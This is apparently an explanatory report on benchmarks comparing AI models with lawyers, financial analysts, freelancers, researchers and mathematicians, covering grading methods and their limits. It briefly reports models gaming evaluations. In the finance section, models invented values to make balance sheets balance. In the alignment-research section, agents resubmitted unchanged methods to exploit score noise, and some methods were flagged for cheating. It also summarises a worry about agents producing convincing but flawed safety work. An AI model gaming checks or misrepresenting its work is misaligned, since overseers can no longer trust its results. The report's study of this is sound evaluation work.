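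The baseline also represents an average lawyer without AI, so it doesn't show how a specialist or a lawyer using one of these products would do. The products are now at least a year old, and newer versions may no longer have some of their weaknesses. In the October 2025 test, they struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for particular citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but checking an answer that combines the laws of several states may require repeating most of the research.

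## Financial and office work graded by practitioners

Benchmarks of office work rely on the opinions of people in the trade, even though the work has outcomes that, unlike a court ruling, are not themselves expert opinions. Whether an acquisition makes money or a client comes back can take years to find out, and it depends on much more than the spreadsheet an analyst prepared. These benchmarks can give very different impressions of the same model. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on one benchmark but completed only 1.7% of projects to a professional standard on another.

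### Comparing deliverables on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval*, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and real estate brokers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay that are done mostly on a computer. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and the practitioner's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design drawing. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

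To grade a model, someone else from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabelled deliverables, including the practitioner's. The model's score is its win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judges its work at least as good as the practitioner's. For each of 220 tasks, OpenAI took three deliverables from each model and gave each deliverable to three graders, which produced nine comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

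A model exactly as good as the practitioners would score more than 50%, because ties count in its favour. If 10% of comparisons ended in ties and the model won half of the rest, it would score 45 + 10 = 55%. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so it came close to matching the practitioners. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders may have guessed which deliverables came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

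Two human graders of the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time. This measure gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie, and coin tosses would score 50%. OpenAI's autograder agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5.

Human grading on this scale is expensive, so other researchers have reused the tasks with models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare the deliverables. In pairwise checks, that model and two others gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, but practitioners might have disagreed with all three.

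Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranks them on its own version of GDPval using Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of its comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task to Sol's 45, so it may have rated lower because it did less work. Elo ratings don't show how often either model matches a professional. The human-graded figure of 47.6% measures this for a 2025 model and probably understates what current models would achieve.

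### How much time a win rate saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a win rate is worth to an office. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task himself if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On the 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, roughly a ninetieth of the professional's time, and its win rate was 39%:

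4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = about 360 minutes

Using the model therefore reduces the office's working time by only 11%, although the model is 90 times faster than the professional. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same calculation gives about 464 minutes, so the professional would have finished sooner without the model.

The formula is too harsh because it treats every losing deliverable as worthless. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other practitioners review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 23% of the ratings, the practitioner thought GPT-5's work was better.

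However, the formula leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that go undetected, and a win rate counts them the same as minor flaws. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a label for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, nearly two in every hundred of its deliverables would be catastrophic.

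### Ten financial workbooks

This difference between average quality and reliability matters even more when the work takes days. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks that each require a financial model, which is an Excel workbook that forecasts a company's finances or estimates what a deal is worth. In one task, a private equity firm is considering buying the games company Electronic Arts. The analyst has to take figures from the company's filings, forecast five years of results, work out how the company would repay the money borrowed for the purchase, and write a presentation recommending for or against a binding offer.

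Finance professionals with two to five years' experience completed ten of the tasks, taking 18.3 hours on average. GPT-5.4 took about an hour and Claude Opus 4.6 about 43 minutes. Graders scored the workbooks against detailed rubrics, with heavier penalties for mistakes that take longer to fix.

| Company or deal | Professional | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Splunk | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
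| Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Merck | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 |
| Rackspace | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Electronic Arts | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Walgreens | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Carnival | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MGM | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| AutoZone | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| Thor | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| **Average** | **77.2** | **70.9** | **61.8** |

GPT-5.4 beat the professional on three workbooks but lost by 28 points on Rackspace, which accounts for 45% of its total deficit. It trailed by 6.3 points on average, but with only ten tasks the standard error is about 3.5, so GPT-5.4 may have been nearly as good as the professionals.

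It was less consistent, though. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was about 6 points for the professionals, 9 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Opus 4.6. Graders also judged whether a colleague should repair each workbook or start again. They thought starting again would be quicker for one of the professionals' ten workbooks, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 scored above 70 on four tasks, but a bank using it would have to check every workbook closely to identify the ones to discard.

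Different people graded the professionals and the models, which weakens the comparison. A finance expert graded the professionals' workbooks, while data annotators with finance degrees, supervised by an analyst, graded the models'. Krumdick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between the annotators' scores and the expert's, but correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If the annotators gave every workbook five points less than the expert would have, most of GPT-5.4's deficit would come from the grading. The professionals were also unpaid volunteers who worked without their usual software add-ons.

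The graders' comments are more informative than the totals. Both models were good at finding and summarising information, but they often typed fixed numbers where the workbook needed formulas, so nobody could update it. In one workbook, a model built about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a standard Excel feature. In others, the models made a balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, invented values.

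The professionals built sound workbooks, but their forecasts were sometimes simplistic. For example, some assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales despite a visible trend. Forecasting was their main weakness, and it is the part of the task that takes the most judgment. Their higher scores therefore show that they built better workbooks, but are much weaker evidence of better financial judgment.

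Krumdick and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an autograder. Without a rubric, its scores correlated at only 0.20 with the human graders'. With a rubric, the correlation rose to about 0.63, but the autograder still scored the models much too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5 and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0 over all 25 tasks. Comparing these figures with the professionals' 77.2 would wrongly suggest that both models had outperformed them.

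### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on what a freelancer's client wants, which is a finished product they can use. It collects 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and audio. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charged an average of $633, though half of the projects cost $200 or less.

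An AI agent, a model with tools for working on a computer, receives the freelancer's original instructions and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether it meets the instructions at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. These agents also had better scaffolding, the software that lets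 a model use tools and work through a long task, so better models may account for only part of the improvement.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% on GDPval, but most of the 94.4% could have happened by chance because nearly all the work failed. If each evaluator accepted 5% of the deliverables at random, two of them would agree 90.5% of the time, and 94.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.4. When evaluators judged which of two agents' deliverables was better, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as agents improve.

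Still, the low scores at launch were probably about right, because many failures were obvious even to an evaluator with little expertise. In a review of about 400 evaluations, 35.7% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

### Why the scores differ so much from GDPval's

GPT-5 took both tests, so the gap between 39% and 1.7% does not come from comparing an old model with a new one. The scoring rule is not the main cause either, because both tests require a model's work to be at least as good as a human's, although the Remote Labor Index also requires work that a client would accept.

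The kind of work explains much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include far more design, video and audio work, where an agent often has to look at or listen to what it has made and correct it, which agents did badly. The few projects that agents completed well included reports, charts for websites, logos and simple audio editing.

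Remote Labor Index projects also take longer, with a median of 11.5 hours, while half of GDPval's 220 graded tasks take a professional five hours or less. On GDPval, models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Disagreement among graders probably widened the gap too, since random mistakes pull a very low score towards 50%. Suppose that GPT-5's work really matched the professional's on only 1.7% of tasks, and that graders picked the wrong side a fifth of the time. It would still score about 21%:

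0.017 × 0.8 + 0.983 × 0.2 = 0.21

This invented example shows that a moderate win rate is weaker evidence than it seems when graders often disagree, though even this much noise would not raise the score to 39%. The problem affects the Remote Labor Index less because it uses the majority of three verdicts and most failures were easy to see.

Even a very high score on either test would not mean that a model could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that both tests' tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. At work, people often have to work out what the task is. When OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client or working in a team.

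### Who should write the rubric

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. JudgmentBench found similarly poor results for lawyers' rubrics. Financial research is harder to grade without a rubric, because an answer has to contain particular figures and a grader can't be expected to look them all up. But experts' rubrics are expensive, and a new company filing can make their figures outdated. Researchers have therefore tried having language models write the rubrics.

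Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that models were considerably worse than people at writing grading criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be difficult and include misleading surface features, and had experts write criteria for each based on the instructions. Graders did substantially better with the experts' criteria than with criteria written by models.

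In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite, but they gave their models much more help. Experts first write general guidance on, for example, which evidence to accept and how to allocate points. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the answer and writes criteria with the expected figures. Claude Opus 5 then opens every source and repeats every calculation. A program rejects any rubric that breaks the rules, for example by giving less than half the points to what the question asked for. A person steps in when the models cannot fix the problem.

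One question asked for two debt ratios. The first version of the rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to a figure needed to calculate them. After review, each ratio was worth 30 points and the figure 15.

Three analysts at LinqAlpha, the company that led the project, compared these machine-written rubrics with expert-written ones on 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather grade with. Each analyst significantly preferred the machine-written rubrics, but the rubrics they preferred may not give the most accurate grades. Analysts from outside the company might also have had different preferences about how finely a rubric should divide the points.

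The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a model that wrote the whole rubric in one step matched only 33% to 46% of the experts' criteria with the right expected value, depending on the benchmark, while the full system matched 41% to 81%. On the benchmark where they tested the system's parts separately, removing the reviews lowered the figure from 61% to 42%. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that models write poor criteria unaided, and suggest that research and checking account for much of the improvement.

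Studies differ on whether an expert's rubric should be the reference standard. Lee and colleagues found errors in some of the experts' rubrics. They also tested their system on *FrontierFinance* (2026), an investment research benchmark with the same name as the workbook benchmark. Its expert rubrics gave points for many facts that the questions did not ask for, and all three analysts preferred the machine-written rubrics. A low match with the expert rubrics there may be due to flaws in the expert rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026), which also compares generated and expert rubrics, omits many datasets after a review of their expert rubrics' quality, so the expert rubrics that remain may be better than human rubrics usually are.

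The choice of rubric can change a score a great deal. When Lee and colleagues graded the same answers with their own rubrics and with the experts' rubrics, the two scores differed by 19 to 22 points on average. That is about three times the gap by which GPT-5.4 trailed the finance professionals, so whether a model appears to beat an expert baseline may depend on who wrote the rubric.

Human grading could help settle which rubric is better, but the available test isn't independent enough, because its graders scored the answers against experts' rubrics. Lee and colleagues used ten finance tasks from *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with human-written criteria in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Their rubrics matched the human graders' rankings of paired answers more often than other automatic methods did, though the lead was within the margin of error. A better test would have practitioners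 compare the answers without a rubric, then check which rubric predicts their choices.

The skill of the people who write the rubrics also matters. *Xpertbench* (2026), whose fields include engineering and the humanities, required its experts to have at least three years' practical experience, pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task. This is stricter than relying on degrees and job titles. But about 61% of its experts came from leading Chinese research institutions and specialist universities, and professional standards can vary between countries and employers.

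Even a carefully made rubric may test judgment only loosely. Lee and colleagues used their system to write a 100-question benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 86.5% for judgment but 68.6% for facts. All six models they tested scored highest on judgment, probably because any well-supported conclusion meets the judgment criteria, while only the right answer meets a factual one. An investor choosing between two models' well-supported recommendations would still not know from these scores which model had the better judgment.

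## Research ideas, rated by experts and then carried out

AI researchers can often carry out an idea within months and see whether it works, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was sound. Experts can therefore rate a research idea before anyone carries it out, and researchers can then compare the ratings with the result.

### From proposal to finished project

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated them alongside ideas from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which ideas were the program's. The raters judged the program's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

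A year later the same team had some of these ideas carried out, as reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They signed up 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without being told whether it came from a person or the model. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out the model's. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

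The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on each of the four measures, significantly more than the human ideas, which lost 0.6 points on the overall score and changed little on the other three.

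Once carried out, the human ideas scored higher than the model's on every measure, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance. It looks significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but four reviews of one project still test only one idea. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their earlier lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

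Neither group did well. The average human project received an overall score just below 4, which on the review form meant that a paper was not good enough for a major AI conference. The researchers had written their ideas for the study, so these may not have been their best.

### What the first reviewers missed

People who rated the proposals often assumed that the experiments would work. One said that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the method brought a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the actual results, and they criticised one of the model's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for doing little better than a basic prompt that asks for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

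Some of the model's proposals included studies that were too expensive to run. One, on prompting models to play people from different cultures, called for native speakers to rate the results, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, and a later reviewer marked the project down for that. Researchers dropped a planned human study from six of the model's 24 ideas in this way, and from none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

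Less careful work could also have lowered the scores of the model's ideas, since the people who carried them out spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas. However, reviewers thought both groups followed their instructions equally faithfully, and gave their code the same average score.

There is also little sign that the experts could tell from a proposal which project would turn out well, whoever wrote it. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the project was carried out was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group, these figures are imprecise, and noise in both sets of ratings pulls them towards zero. A benchmark that graded research proposals by expert opinion alone would have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the human researchers.

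Expert reviewers still made the final judgment, but they now had results to look at. The results left less room for opinion about whether a method worked, but how exciting a paper is remains a matter of opinion. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote them is now old.

### Two research questions given to agents

People did all the experiments in that study, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out the whole project. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents could not look up the findings because neither paper was public.

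The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 (rejection) and the data paper a 1 (strong rejection).

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed servers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

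The problems began when early experiments failed. The agent working on data tables tested six approaches, mainly on artificial data, dropped them within 14 hours, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the choice of experiments was bizarre and that the agent had justified it afterwards. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

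Both agents could also ask a fresh copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Its reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs when it mentioned the decisive fact but did not act on it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have made the same recommendations.

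Kirgis and colleagues reran the question about data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and contributed nothing new. The failure was therefore not limited to one model or one piece of software.

Even so, two case studies can't show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. No human researcher attempted the questions under the same limits. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway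 pace, which may have influenced the design. They have released the reviews so that others can judge for themselves.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

Researchers can't run every experiment, so they need to predict which ones will work. These predictions are easier to test than judgments of a whole paper's quality because they can be checked against the experiment's result. As with forecasts of public events, the main danger is that a model has already had access to the result.

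An early test was BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and rewrote each so that the study had a different but plausible result. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned a higher probability. Models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

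To check for leaked answers, the researchers measured how predictable each abstract was for a model and compared this with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but very predictable for a model, the model has probably memorised it. The abstracts didn't show this pattern, although the Gettysburg Address did. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online before training.

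It is less clear that BrainBench tests prediction. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences may hint at what they found. Models did much worse when given only the sentences with the result, which could mean they had been reasoning from the method or using such hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well, so a high score does not require reading an abstract the way a scientist does.

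Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its safety rules, without any results. They asked it which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. They had trained it on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

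The researchers then gave 45 difficult pairs of NLP research ideas to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%), a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Using only the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have raised the human score to 27. The experts clearly found the task hard, but the evidence that the model was better at it is modest.

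The safeguards against leaks were fairly strong. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool could find only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which used ideas from the 2024 study and had each taken human researchers about 100 hours. The model got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

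Without the extra training, leading models scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description somewhat understates the models' performance, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a model guessing at random each time would score only 25%. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that in some other studies models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance.

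GPT-4.1 still scored about 48% after being trained to write out its reasoning before answering, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor. The successful version gives only a verdict, so a researcher who disagrees with it has no argument to examine. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also trained models on past results, and found that small models trained this way matched or outperformed much larger models without this training.

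### Knowing when a prediction is reliable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many questions required a number or a written answer, which made them hard to guess. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%, but experts have an advantage that these averages don't show.

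Experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating. At these rates, if a laboratory skipped ten experiments because the results seemed obvious, an expert would predict about eight of the results correctly and a model about two.

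On BrainBench, models were more often right when they were more confident, which seems to contradict this. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model may carry some information about its reliability that isn't reflected in its stated confidence. The SciPredict questions were also much harder.

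All the SciPredict questions come from papers published after March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. This safeguard is less reliable for newer models, whose training data may include those papers.

### Methods scored by their measured effect

Experts don't need to score an idea if a computer can measure whether it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) scored ideas this way for alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model, testing them, and building on one another's results.

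The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share achieved = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gives honest answers to 60% of the questions before training and 70% afterwards, the method has achieved 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 25%. The researchers combined these shares across several benchmarks so that a method with no improvement on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

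For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, which the team then implemented. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn against reading this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Researchers might have fixed some of those ideas if they had been given a second attempt.

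The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The humans had far fewer chances to be lucky, with only about four ideas for each failure. Some agents tried to exploit the random error by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, out of 1,601 methods in total.

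For all ten failures, the agents' top methods also improved the models on a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen, so luck does not fully explain the results. These results are good evidence that agents can find methods that work when a benchmark defines success, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than the researchers.

The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents began by reading published human research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a training technique that built on an earlier human paper.

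### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of a researcher's judgment, deciding what to try next, separately from programming skill. The model describes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Twenty-four experts did the same tasks with the same programming model, and the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks was the baseline.

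The main score compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 40 / 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

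In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent NLP papers, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, and other models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valued one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that choosing this way was better than taking the experiment the model wrote down first.

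Feedback probably explains the difference between these results. Models in TasteVal get a score after each submission, so they can recover from a poor choice. Kanke's models had to choose without a score. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested got experimental results, but no score to show whether they had answered the question or given up too early. Models therefore seem good at proposing reasonable experiments and improving on a clear score, but much worse at judging in advance which of their ideas are worth the effort and at recognising when a whole project needs a new direction. The TasteVal result comes from a newer model than the one Kirgis and colleagues tested, so some of the difference may be due to progress in the models.

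More feedback may not improve models' best ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers automatically carried out models' ideas and used the results as a reward in training. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, and the ideas became more alike.

Many research questions have no score to learn from. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are like this. They worry that agents could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, and that developers would then trust an unsafe system. The reviewers in the 2024 study had no results to check, and they gave their highest ratings to the ideas whose ratings later fell the most.

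## Mathematical proofs, where a machine can check the experts

A hidden error in a convincing argument is easier to expose in mathematics than in most research, because a computer can check a proof written in the right form. Like a philosophical argument, a proof consists only of reasoning, and no experiment or later event confirms it. But mathematicians agree on which steps are allowed in a proof, so checking a single step needs no judgment.

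### What a formal check covers

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that a specialist can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify it. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. His first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal check confirmed it in November 2026.

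Formalizing a proof used to take experts a long time, but language models can now do much of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said it could repeat the job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. It reported finding 96 errors that human referees had missed in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

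Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalizes Helfgott's theorem with a careless definition under which every odd number counts as prime. The theorem would then be trivial, because any odd number above 5 is 3 + 3 plus another odd number (15 = 3 + 3 + 9), and Lean would accept the proof. Only a reader who knows what "prime" should mean would notice the mistake. Quanta also reports that Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalized 26 textbooks, and that the work turned out to be full of errors.

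Even a sound formal proof may not verify the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, in Lean, did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that no computer has checked.

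Checking a formal statement is still far less work than checking a proof, because the reader needs only the statement and the definitions behind it. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and a computer checked the proof itself. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

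### How autograders mark ordinary proofs

Most proofs are not formal, so grading thousands of them quickly requires an autograder. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested how well autograders grade proofs at the level of an advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate course. They took 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten subjects and reworded them to make models less likely to recognise them. Five models then attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

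Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. They used a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental failure of logic and 0.9 meant small gaps in the explanation. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The graders gave full credit to any valid proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution.

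The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and all three autograders in the table passed more. The last two columns give the published error rates as numbers of proofs out of 100, of which the experts would pass about 68 and fail about 32. For Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro, the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Autograder | Pass rate | Bad proofs passed, of 32 | Good proofs failed, of 68 |
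|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 12 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 24 | 2 |

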